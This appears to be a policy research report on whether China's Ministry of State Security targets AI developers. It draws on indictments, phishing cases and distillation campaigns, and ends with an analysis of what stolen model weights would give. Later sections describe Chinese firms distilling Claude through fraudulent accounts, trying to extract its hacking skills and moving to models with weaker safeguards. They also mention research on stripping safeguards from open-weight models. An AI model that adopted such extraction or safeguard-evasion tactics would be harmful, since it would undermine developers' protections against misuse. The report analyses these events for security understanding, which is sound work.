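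The overlap between the malware used against OpenAI and a tool used by MSS hackers is almost no evidence that a bureau was behind the attempt. The malware, SugarGh0st, is a modified version of an older program, Gh0stRAT. According to the Hubei indictment, one member of the Hubei group emailed a variant of Gh0stRAT to another in 2015, but Chinese-speaking hackers of all kinds have used the program for years.

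The group's other activities don't settle the question either. Its earlier targets included an American telecoms company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body. OpenAI also found ChatGPT accounts that shared the group's infrastructure. Their users had asked for help breaking into a car manufacturer's systems and asked which email themes would interest government employees. The group seems to have had many assignments, of which AI was one. That would fit an MSS contractor, but also hackers who worked for the army or for several customers at once.

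### Hackers posing as an Anthropic employee

In February 2026, an AI policy analyst at an American think tank received an email that appeared to come from a senior employee of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The sender asked for feedback on the US military's use of Claude, then a controversial subject. Proofpoint attributes the email to TA419, a group it considers "China-aligned" and first described publicly that October.

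*China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the group tried other identities from July 8. The hackers posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. They invited experts to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" that didn't exist, or to contribute to a Senate report on export controls.

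These messages contained nothing malicious. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) explains that the hackers waited for a reply before sending a link, which led through several other sites to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. The page relayed information between the victim and Microsoft, so the victim could enter a password and a one-time code and complete a real login while the hackers copied the session cookie, the small file that keeps a user signed in. With the cookie, they could open the account without the password or another code.

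The hackers used the name of an Anthropic employee to get replies from people outside the company, mainly at think tanks, universities and law firms. They were not targeting Anthropic's own systems. Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026) reports fewer than ten targets in a handful of organisations. Otto notes that Proofpoint didn't identify any victims or say whether the hackers got into any accounts.

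Proofpoint believes the group wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy rather than to steal technology (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). The group's history supports that reading. Since at least April 2025 it has targeted experts on defence, energy and foreign policy in the United States and Japan, and AI policy appears to be a recent addition. A policy expert's mailbox might contain correspondence with people at AI developers, but it is unlikely to contain a model's architecture.

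The campaign resembles some recorded MSS hacking. In July 2020, after the US Secretary of State called China's claims in the South China Sea "completely unlawful", the Hubei group sent malicious emails to an American national security think tank and to a China research institute at the US Naval War College. At other times the group posed as well-known American journalists. But these methods are common, and Proofpoint doesn't directly link TA419 to the Chinese government, let alone to an MSS bureau.

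The way this case was attributed to China also makes it weaker evidence of what China wants. According to Stan, Proofpoint based the attribution on the malware, the servers and the choice of targets, which matched the usual interests of Chinese spies. The malware and servers are independent evidence. But if analysts call a group Chinese partly because it targets people China would want to spy on, those targets can't fully count as new evidence that China is interested in them.

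### Thefts from research bodies

Google has described a group that broke into research facilities, though it's less certain that the group took anything related to AI. In June 2026, The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* reported that the group, known as UNC6508, had secretly stolen data from them for more than a year. Its interests between 2023 and 2025 included defence intelligence and military strategy in the Indo-Pacific.

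A possible connection to AI research emerged three months later, after Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a study of how hackers misuse AI. In *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*, Morris summarises Google's findings and mentions a group, tracked since 2023, that had also targeted "proprietary AI research in North America". The group is probably UNC6508, which *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) names as the suspect in the same intrusions. Morris adds that China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations.

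If so, this is the best public sign so far that a China-linked group with a record of successful thefts has looked for AI research. It is far from proof of a theft from a frontier developer. Ticong describes the group's targets as academic, medical and military research organisations, and targeting proprietary research does not mean the group obtained it. The group's military interests also make it unclear whether it wanted AI methods in general or only their use in weapons and intelligence.

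### CrowdStrike's figures and its headline

The broadest claim about Chinese theft of AI comes from a security company's report on the whole technology industry. CrowdStrike (2026) covers April 1, 2025 to March 31, 2026, and attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions at technology companies to China-nexus groups. CrowdStrike headlined its June 9 press release "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". In its summary of the report, the company writes more cautiously that China wants to be self-sufficient in important new technologies, "so AI capabilities are likely a high-value target".

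The headline describes something that has happened, but the summary's wording is a prediction based on China's policy. Neither document names an AI developer as a victim or describes the theft of a model, a training method or any other identifiable AI asset. The most specific motive in the summary is that of a group that attacked technology companies in East and Southeast Asia, particularly their mail systems, perhaps to read government communications. The summary also mentions that Chinese groups break into technology companies to reach their customers. Both motives are familiar from the indictments, and neither depends on the victim having AI worth stealing.

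The 58% figure is a share of intrusions by states against the whole technology industry, so it leaves out ordinary crime. CrowdStrike separately attributes to one North Korean group 47% of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations against the industry, in which a person types commands inside the victim's network. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so they must be shares of different things. Neither document gives the number of intrusions behind the 58%, and readers cannot work out from it how many AI companies Chinese hackers attacked.

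CrowdStrike also describes a password-spraying campaign by a China-nexus group it calls Murky Panda. Password spraying means trying a few common passwords on many accounts, which avoids the lockouts that follow repeated guesses at one account. According to the summary, the group carried out these attacks "against more than 340 primarily U.S.-based organizations across sectors", with technology among the most affected. According to the press release, the campaign "impacted more than 340 U.S.-based entities", a statement that appears under a heading about stealing technology for Beijing's AI ambitions.

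Some of the 340 organisations were outside the United States, many were in industries other than technology, and the company doesn't say how many of the guesses worked. The summary therefore doesn't support the conclusion, easily drawn from the press release alone, that Chinese hackers had broken into 340 American technology companies to steal AI. A campaign this wide is also poor evidence of interest in any one kind of secret.

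The Washington Times repeated the stronger version two days later, when it quoted the press release and told readers that the hackers behind the 58% were "especially seeking access to targeted AI assets". CrowdStrike may be right that these groups increasingly want AI, and it sees far more intrusions than outsiders do. But it also sells protection against them, and the two documents give its informed judgement about motive without a case that others could check.

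### Stolen weights

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public case of the MSS or one of its bureaus taking a frontier model's weights. That alone proves little, but even those with the most reason to publicise a case don't appear to have one. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that China is stealing American AI on a large scale, but the "highest-profile method" it identifies is distillation, which requires no break-in.

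There has been at least one criminal case over stolen AI secrets, but it involved an insider. In March 2024, prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI says China linked group tried to phish its employees* (2024). An insider may not need to hack anything, and the MSS has used insiders before, when two employees of the French engine maker helped the Jiangsu officers.

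## How are MSS targets chosen, and do AI models, weights and research fit?

In *Book Research News; China Tech Transfer Wisdom from Craig Allen* (2025), Matthew Brazil, a historian of Chinese intelligence, writes that researchers who rely on open sources "still know very little" about how MSS officers get their tasks. Indictments help somewhat, because prosecutors often describe what happened just before a break-in. Judging by these accounts, targets are chosen in three main ways: a state company needs a technology, a political event makes an organisation interesting, or a contractor picks a victim and looks for a buyer afterwards.

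An AI developer could become a target in any of these ways. But there is little direct evidence for the simpler account people usually have in mind, in which Beijing puts AI in a national plan and the MSS then sets out to steal it.

### Technology that a state company needs

Aircraft engines are the best example. According to SecurityWeek, the hacking began in January 2010, just after the state-owned planemaker COMAC announced it had chosen a foreign engine for its C919 airliner. CFM International, a joint venture between General Electric (GE) and the French company Safran, supplied the engine. Computer Weekly's *Researchers reveal the cyber campaign that built China's new airliner* reports that the Chinese government almost immediately told COMAC and another state company to build a Chinese version. The MSS assigned its Jiangsu department to get the technology, and the department put two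 officers in charge, according to *Building China's Comac C919 airplane involved a lot of hacking, report says*. Roll Call's *Report underground hackers and spies helped China steal jet secrets* (2019) quotes a reference to "state directives" to fill technology gaps.

That account covers every step from industrial plan to break-in, but all four articles summarise the same report by CrowdStrike, which inferred the chain of command from outside. The U.S. Department of Justice claimed less when it announced its charges. It said that a state-owned company was developing a comparable engine at the time, but didn't allege that the company had asked for the thefts. The earliest break-in the department dates happened no later than January 8, 2010, at Capstone Turbine, a Los Angeles gas-turbine maker that prosecutors don't list among the airliner engine's suppliers. The timing therefore fits CrowdStrike's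 account slightly less well than it first seems to.

Part of this account was tested at the trial of Xu Yanjun (not the Xu Zewei of the Shanghai case), who was responsible for foreign aviation technology in the Jiangsu department's scientific and technical intelligence unit. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States v. Xu* (2024) and described his method. Xu and his colleagues invited engineers from foreign aviation companies to give talks in China. Before a visit, he met Chinese experts from state aviation companies or a Nanjing university and told them which technology he wanted. The experts then met the visitor, analysed what they had obtained, assessed its value, and worked out what to ask for next. When Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, agents recovered a photo of a handwritten note with a diagram and detailed questions about GE's composite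 fan blades.

This is the best public evidence of how a bureau turns an industry's needs into a list of things to collect, but it is incomplete. The court didn't explain where Xu got his list. He told the experts what he wanted before the visits, so they may have refined the list without having written it.

The AI equivalent would be an MSS officer consulting engineers at a Chinese AI company and coming away with questions about how an American rival trains its models. There seems to be no public case like this. COMAC was a single state-owned company that lacked a particular product, whereas the leading Chinese AI developers are mostly private companies that compete with each other, so the MSS would have to decide which of them to help. That choice might not be very difficult, since prosecutors in the Hubei case describe the MSS as stealing for Chinese commercial firms in general.

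It's also hard to guess which bureau would get the job. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) links the Jiangsu department to a decade of aerospace targeting, so some bureaus may specialise by technology. Brazil cites a 2016 list in which bureaus specialise by region, with Shanghai covering the United States and Zhejiang covering northern Europe. He thinks recent cases show such divisions breaking down, and that the ministry may now give a job to whichever bureau can do it soonest.

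### Political events and emergencies

The Hubei group often reacted to the news. In March 2018, hours after China promised to respond to an American tariff, it attacked one of the largest steel companies in the United States. Eight days later the hackers registered a second web address, which imitated an international forum on the steel trade. They kept malicious software on the company's network until May. When the company began to remove it in late April, they temporarily cut its connection to their server to hide a second program they had installed as a backup. According to the Justice Department, the software let them "access and surveil" the company. Prosecutors don't say which data the hackers took, but the timing suggests that they cared more about the trade dispute than about how to make steel.

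In 2018, the same group targeted the Norwegian government and got into a Norwegian managed service provider. American lawmakers nominated the leaders of Hong Kong's 2014 protests for the Nobel Peace Prize that February, and in July the hackers started looking up the members of the committee that awards it.

Prosecutors say the hackers acted "in response to" these events but don't describe any orders. A few hours leaves very little time for a request to go from Beijing to Wuhan and back, so the group may have had standing permission to react, or may have guessed what its superiors would want. The Guangdong hackers did guess, at least sometimes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Li Xiaoyu* (2020), they reacted to the government's "perceived desires", for example by targeting a pastor in Chengdu days after the provincial government banned his church.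 Other targets had nothing to do with the news. In 2018 the Hubei group was still sending tracking emails to four of the 12 organisations that two of its members had listed in December 2014.

AI is now a political subject that could prompt this kind of hacking. The Commerce Department, which administers U.S. restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, was a target before those restrictions began. The Hubei group sent tracking emails to department officials in 2018 and March 2022. In May 2018 a former i-Soon employee sent links to fake login pages to about 63 accounts at the department and its trade agency. That attempt failed, partly because the agency required a second proof of identity at login. Prosecutors don't connect any of these emails with chips or AI.

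An AI developer is now in a similar position to the steel company. It has a stake in a dispute between the two governments, and its executives talk to the officials who make the rules. Hackers who wanted to follow the dispute would look for those conversations and would have no particular reason to seek the model weights. The group that posed as an Anthropic employee was apparently looking for conversations of this kind.

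The pandemic is a better guide to how quickly the bureaus can turn to a new technology. No five-year plan had called for COVID-19 research, yet prosecutors allege that early in 2020 a Shanghai officer was directing a contractor to researchers' mailboxes. The Guangdong hackers were probing vaccine developers within days of their announcements. If Chinese officials came to see some ability of AI models as equally urgent, the bureaus could presumably shift just as fast, with no warning from their earlier choices of target. But a pandemic is an unusually strong reason to hurry, and nobody has shown that the MSS treats AI with the same urgency.

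### Contractors who choose for themselves

The Guangdong hackers found many of their victims by using business news, consulting firms' websites and ordinary search engines to work out who had information worth taking. They sold the stolen information in China or gave it to the MSS. They also went back to old victims, sometimes years later.

i-Soon worked both to order and on its own initiative, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wu Haibo*. In August 2017 two of its managers drew up a list of organisations that criticised the Communist Party, and the company later attacked one of them, a news service funded by the US government. When it offered emails from the New York State Assembly to MSS bureaus, its sales pitch was a message to the assembly from members of a religious group that China bans.

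A contractor's speculative break-in can also lead to orders from a state agency. i-Soon's staff tried to sell access to the mailboxes of an American religious organisation, and prosecutors say the offer led to "further interest and direction" from at least one of the agencies. Anyone investigating the later stages would have found a state agency directing the operation, although i-Soon had access to the organisation's email server before the agency was involved.

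In the indictment, prosecutors say i-Soon "worked with" at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries, in at least 31 provinces and municipalities, and sold its products to "multiple bureaus". CyberScoop's *US indicts 12 Chinese nationals for vast espionage attack spree* overstates the market described there by reporting that i-Soon sold stolen data to at least 43 bureaus. Prosecutors also say the bureaus sometimes operate independently, so a contractor whom one bureau turns away can try another.

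Hackers who pick victims from the business news will often come across AI developers, so AI fits this route easily. But contractors also need to sell what they steal, and the only stolen goods that prosecutors describe i-Soon selling to the MSS are email and access to it. They don't describe a bureau buying source code or model weights. A contractor who obtained a frontier model might do better to offer it to a Chinese AI company. That would still be a serious theft for the developer, but it would be little evidence of what the MSS wants.

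Even hackers on a bureau's operation sometimes work for themselves. In the Jiangsu case, a hacker named Zhang Zhang-Gui gave a friend versions of the malware that the group had used against Capstone Turbine. The friend used them to attack a San Diego computer technology company for more than a year and a half. An AI developer that finds a bureau's malware on its network therefore can't be sure that the bureau ordered the attack.

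### China's plans for AI

Chinese leaders have repeatedly declared AI a national priority. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for mobilising resources nationwide and for self-reliance in AI (Xinhua, 2025, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI*). The "AI Plus" policy followed that August. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services, government and international cooperation. In November 2025, the chief engineer of China's internet regulator said the country would keep prioritising AI in its current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030 (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*).

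These plans set out what ministries, local governments and companies should build, but they don't order intelligence collection. Before a plan leads to a break-in, someone has to decide that China lacks a particular piece of knowledge and can't easily get it openly. Someone also has to assign the job to a bureau or give a contractor an incentive to do it. In the engine case, Xu's questions about fan blades are evidence of those later steps, but for AI only the plans are public.

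China's published plans can be a poor predictor of what indictments cover. Semiconductors have been a priority of Chinese industrial policy for more than a decade, yet they barely appear in the nine cases.

AI Plus is also mainly about using AI in factories, hospitals, schools and city management, and Xi too put applications first. A government with those aims needs cheap, dependable models in large numbers, but it may not need the best foreign one. The science part of the policy is closer to what a frontier developer knows, since it includes foundation models for research and the automation of research and development.

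According to CrowdStrike, the hacking in the engine case was meant to let China make all the C919's parts at home, so stealing was a means to self-reliance. The case is a reason to doubt that the repeated calls for self-reliance mean China would rather invent than steal.

### The minister's article about Claude Mythos

The most direct public comment on frontier models by anyone at the MSS comes from its head, Chen Yixin. On September 13, 2026, the journal of China's internet regulator published an article signed by Chen that named two American models: Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find software flaws on its own, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to the summary in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), Chen wrote that the models mark a point at which AI is making it much faster to find flaws and write malware, and easier to weaponise both, putting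 China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China and didn't discuss China's own use of AI for hacking. Cyber-attacks were the second of his six risks, after the risk that hostile forces would use AI to fabricate political rumours and stir up opposition cheaply. He also complained about foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", meaning models whose developers don't release the weights.

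The article is good evidence that the minister knows what these models can do and takes it seriously, but much weaker evidence that he wants to steal them. Chen writes for this journal regularly. A year earlier he used it to accuse unnamed countries of holding back China's cyber industry (Jiang, 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*). *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* (Liu) reports that an older article of his warned about AI-driven "cognitive warfare". The 2026 article came out the day before China's National Cybersecurity Week began, when officials would be expected to warn about cyber threats. If Chen had ordered his bureaus to get hold of Mythos, he would also have good reason not to draw attention to it in a journal.

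Still, an intelligence service that believes a rival has a powerful new weapon will normally want to know how it works. This is an inference from how such services generally behave, and it applies equally to the MSS.

There is clearly demand in China for models with these abilities. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, compared Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China must develop its own equivalent (OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*). 360 sells cyber defence, so he had a commercial reason to sound alarmed. Martin also mentions an Anthropic report about a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates in Hunan, that used Claude to look for software flaws and found several zero-days in a major security product. They did this without the model's weights, and Martin does not connect them to the MSS.

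### Research secrets, code and designs

AI research secrets are much like what hackers have stolen before. In 2015 the Guangdong hackers took 64 gigabytes of data from a Maryland company that makes advanced materials, including what its products contained, how it made them and how they performed in tests. Prosecutors say the files would have shown competitors what the company was working on and saved them research costs. The hackers took the design of a treatment for a common chronic disease from a Californian drug company, along with the toxicity and dosing studies. They also took plans for medical devices and the machines that make them from the American arm of a Japanese manufacturer.

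An AI developer's records of how it trained a model, which experiments failed and how the model scored are the same sort of knowledge. Xu, an MSS officer, was looking for just this kind of know-how about fan blades, so the evidence of MSS interest in it doesn't depend on hackers who also stole for themselves.

Source code is a weaker match, because prosecutors don't link the code stolen by the Guangdong pair to the MSS. They also don't link the MSS to the pair's theft of a Swedish games company's developer keys and certificates, which programmers use to prove that software is genuine.

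Engineering drawings are the closest comparison for chip and data-centre designs. The Guangdong hackers took 1.2 terabytes from a mechanical engineering company, including drawings of parts for gas turbines. The Jiangsu officers' interest in engines shows that bureaus want some hardware designs, but prosecutors in the nine cases mention no stolen chip designs or data-centre plans.

The hacking record has no obvious match for training data. Hackers took large collections of personal information, such as the details of millions of students and teachers from an American educational software company, but that isn't the sort of text or code that developers train models on.

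### Email, customers and policy contacts

Staff email is the asset that most clearly fits the MSS's past targets. i-Soon mostly sold email, and the MSS was particularly interested in foreign ministries' correspondence with American officials. In late 2022, a former i-Soon manager tried to sell mailboxes from South Korea's foreign ministry to the MSS, which was most interested in one connected with a South Korean office in the United States.

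Senior staff at frontier AI developers also correspond with American officials about subjects such as export controls, military contracts and safety tests. A bureau that collects political intelligence could want those messages even if it had no interest in how models work. Researchers' mailboxes would also contain technical secrets.

It is less clear whether what customers type into a model fits the pattern. The Tianjin and Hubei hackers repeatedly broke into service providers to reach their customers' files, and the Hubei group's hacking exposed phone records. i-Soon sold the police a spreadsheet of internet addresses in China used to visit a banned newspaper's website, so that they could find its readers. A developer's chat logs could serve all these purposes. But a police officer made that request to i-Soon, and prosecutors don't describe an MSS bureau asking for a technology company's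 user records. Chen's article lists espionage and data leaks among the risks of AI, so his ministry has at least thought about what such records might reveal.

### Software flaws and encryption

The bureaus' hackers use undisclosed software flaws, known as zero-days, and sometimes run short of them. When one of the Guangdong hackers couldn't get into the mail server of a Burmese human rights group, he asked an MSS officer for help, and the officer gave him a zero-day for a popular web browser. i-Soon advertised a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal". In late 2016 the Hubei group used a zero-day to get into a defence contractor on Long Island through one of its subsidiaries.

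A developer whose models find hundreds of such flaws will hold details of many that nobody has fixed yet, and an MSS bureau could use a list of them immediately. However, none of the documents discussed here describes hackers stealing unpublished flaws from the people who found them, and prosecutors don't say where the MSS officer got the browser flaw.

Unpublished findings about encryption would interest any intelligence service, but the indictments describe nothing like the theft of such findings. Exploiting one could also take far more expertise than using a ready-made zero-day.

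### The nearest precedent for weights

Nothing in the indictments is really like a set of weights. They are the product of very expensive research and are useful as soon as someone runs them on suitable computers, but reading them reveals almost nothing about how the developer made them.

Stolen drug designs are similar in the first respect, since the chemical structure of a promising drug fits in a small file and may have taken years to find. But the thief still has to manufacture the drug and test it on people before it is useful. The source code of the Massachusetts medical devices is closer to a finished product, though it only works inside those devices. The unreleased video game that the Guangdong hackers took from a Californian company is closer still, because a thief could build it from the source code and play it, but it has no obvious intelligence use.

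The best comparison is probably the engineering software that the same hackers stole from a Belgian company in 2018. They took about 142 gigabytes from the company in all. Such software calculates how air or liquid flows around an object, so that engineers can test a design without building it. Like an AI model, it is a general tool that does skilled technical work for whoever runs it, and a thief with the source code can run it without a licence.

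Model weights differ from the source code of flow software in two important ways. Engineers can read source code, learn from it and change it in detail, but even the people who trained a model mostly don't understand its weights. Flow software also runs on computers that any engineering company can buy, while a frontier model needs a large number of advanced AI chips. The precedent is weak evidence about the MSS too, because the Belgian theft may have been purely for profit.

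The ministry might also want a model's weights for its own hacking. i-Soon offered MSS and police officers software for doing their own hacking, including a program that sent deceptive emails and copied victims' websites, and another that cracked passwords. It also charged extra for analysing stolen data. A model that finds software flaws and reads thousands of emails overnight could do much of the same work, so its weights would be useful to spies as well as to Chinese industry. But buying from a Chinese supplier is very different from stealing from a foreign company. In both cases where prosecutors describe officers using one of i-Soon's tools, the officers were police, not MSS.

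### How well each asset fits

The grades below depend on whether MSS-linked hackers have taken something similar before and whether there is evidence a bureau wanted that kind of thing. A strong fit meets both criteria, a moderate fit meets one or falls somewhat short on both, and a weak fit meets neither except by a loose comparison. The grades don't measure how valuable an asset is or how hard it would be to steal. Weights may be a developer's most valuable asset and still get a low grade because they are new.

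| What the developer holds | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff communications, including policy contacts | Strong | Hackers took email in at least five of the nine cases, and the MSS bought access to mailboxes |
| Research secrets | Strong | Hackers took test results and manufacturing processes, and an MSS officer sought similar know-how about fan blades; no known request concerns AI |
| Customer data | Moderate | Hackers often broke into service providers to reach customers' files, but the one known request for a website's user records came from the police |
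| Source code | Moderate | Hackers took it from several companies, but prosecutors trace none of it to the MSS |
| Unpublished software flaws | Moderate | Bureaus use zero-days and supply them to hackers, but there is no known theft of flaws from the people who found them |
| Chip and data-centre designs | Moderate | Bureaus wanted engine designs and hackers took many engineering drawings, but no stolen chip design appears in the nine cases |
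| Weights | Weak | The nearest precedent is engineering software that hackers may have stolen for profit; Chen's article is evidence of concern about such models, not of an order to take them |
| Training data | Weak | Hackers took personal records, which are not much like it, and much training data is public or for sale |
| Findings on encryption | Weak | Any intelligence service could use them, but no case involves anything similar |

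## What would theft give China that it cannot get more cheaply?

Chinese companies already copy much of what American models can do without breaking into networks. They can also download each other's models, read published research and hire people. For a company that wants a good commercial model, these routes are probably cheaper than stealing a frontier developer's weights. But an intelligence service has different needs, some of which are hard to meet without theft.

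Theft can be cheap. i-Soon charged at most about $75,000 to break into an inbox, and an AI researcher's inbox can hold the results of years of work. The argument that hacking costs more than the alternatives applies to model weights, which are much harder to steal unnoticed than emails.

### Distillation by Chinese companies

To distil a model, a company sends it many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The answers are more useful if they include the stronger model's written reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn the steps as well as the result. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that do it to a competitor's model without permission.

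In their September 8 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. American developers restrict use from China, so the companies went through resellers known as "transfer stations", through cloud providers, and through premium subscriptions that whole teams shared. The agencies say distillation greatly shortened development and cut the cost of training, and they call it the "critical core" of the companies' work on AI models.

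The agencies publish little of their evidence, and some of their dates conflict with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 dates from January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

Anthropic has published more detail, and it could see the requests directly. In February 2026, according to the law and policy website Just Security, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much larger.

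| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges. The periods differ, so the table makes DeepSeek look smaller than it was. DeepSeek's daily rate in July was about half of Alibaba's average. Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic had measured, reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day and targeted Claude's written reasoning. Some of the growth since February may reflect better detection.

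Companies did all of this. The agencies say it happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they don't claim there that officials ordered it. They don't mention the MSS in their summary or in their entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot, although CISA and the FBI have named the ministry in other advisories when they thought it was responsible. Anthropic also attributes the campaigns to companies. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood placed distillation alongside ordinary espionage and methods China might use in future, and argued that such methods would eventually involve substantial support from its security services. Nothing cited here shows that this has happened.

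China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations. Its *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) says they have no basis in fact or law, calls distillation common practice, and accuses the United States of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models too. The ministry had responded similarly when US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that it denied the practice and defended it in the same statement. The complaint about double standards has some force, but Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to use, and distilling those is different from using false identities and stolen payment cards to get into a closed model.

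It is less clear how much of China's progress depends on distillation. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. But Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who didn't think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance, even though his company has every reason to complain about it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate distillation's effect, and that it matters less as training methods change.

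Recent delays are evidence on the other side. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Z.AI missed a November release date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.AI was getting something from distillation that it couldn't easily get another way.

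If distillation becomes harder, theft might become more attractive. But *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's known response so far to losing access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models has been to distil Google's and Meta's instead.

### Open-weight models, papers and hiring

Several leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, so anyone, including the MSS, can download the models, run them in private and train them further. According to Uren, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. The institute looked at Chinese models from mid-April. Kimi K3, which came later, ranked third on one independent index and second on another, though its developer, Moonshot, said it still trailed the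 most powerful closed models.

An incident the same month shows how useful a model a few months behind the frontier can be. Hugging Face, an American AI company, wanted to investigate a break-in on its network, but frontier models' safeguards hindered the work because it involved real attack code. The company instead ran Z.AI's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. That work was defensive, but sorting through stolen files or looking for a way across a victim's network is fairly similar. A bureau could use the same model for those tasks at no charge and without telling anyone. Beijing is reportedly considering export limits on new open-weight models, but these would presumably not affect a Chinese ministry.

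Papers and hiring provide some of the knowledge that distillation doesn't. Chinese developers publish technical reports on their models, such as DeepSeek's on V3, so they can learn from each other as well as from abroad. A researcher who leaves an American developer for a Chinese one brings years of judgement about what works. This can be legal unless the researcher also takes files, as prosecutors accused the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of doing.

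American models can even help with the research. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to work on model architecture and to build simulated environments for training its models. SenseTime, another Chinese company, used Claude to launch training runs and monitor them.

Chinese officials might well decide that stealing weights isn't worth the trouble. Chinese companies have come within months of the frontier by methods that mostly risk the loss of accounts, although US officials now also threaten sanctions. A state agency's attempt to break into Anthropic or OpenAI could fail and, if discovered, would probably bring a much harsher response. The ministry also already has capable models it can run on its own computers.

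### What only theft would give

Distillation works only if the distiller can query the model. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Models that developers are still testing are also out of reach. Anyone in China who wants one of these models has to steal it or break into the systems of an organisation that has access.

Distillers can't always get the abilities that an intelligence service would want most, even from public models. Before it released GLM 5.3, Z.AI tried to extract the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top public model. It eventually gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Anthropic saw Z.AI's employees switch to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

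The MSS can get a model without safeguards without stealing weights, which weakens one reason for theft, although it can't get an unrestricted copy of the best model that way. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards don't carry over to models that other companies distil from it, and Uren cites research from May 2026 showing that people can quickly remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges contained little about either.

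Privacy may matter more, because anyone who uses an American model through a reseller sends their questions to the developer. Some Chinese users did this without knowing it, because Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. One of them, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance data about a single person, including video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside army facilities. DeepSeek also passed on requests from engineers building a case-management system for a city police bureau.

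An MSS officer who used Claude to sort stolen email would risk Anthropic seeing the activity. Anthropic would see nothing if the ministry ran a stolen copy of the model on its own computers. But a Chinese open-weight model offers the same privacy, so privacy is a reason to steal a frontier model only if the work needs a frontier model's capabilities.

Finding software flaws may be work of that kind. If Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is as worried about models such as Mythos as his article suggests, his ministry could use a copy to search foreign systems for ways in, and to find and fix flaws in China's own systems before anyone else found them. The second use would be worthwhile even for a government that planned no attacks, and no company could sell the ministry Mythos for either purpose. Both uses are inferred from Chen's stated fears.

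Stolen weights would also be the ideal source for distillation. Whoever held them could ask unlimited questions without the risk of losing an account, and could read the model's full reasoning, which Anthropic now shows only in summary. They could also see the probability the model gave each possible next word, which teaches a smaller model more than the chosen word alone. A Chinese company could then use this material to improve and release a model of its own design, which outsiders would find much harder to recognise than a copy of the original. The MSS could help Chinese industry in this way without giving any company the stolen weights.

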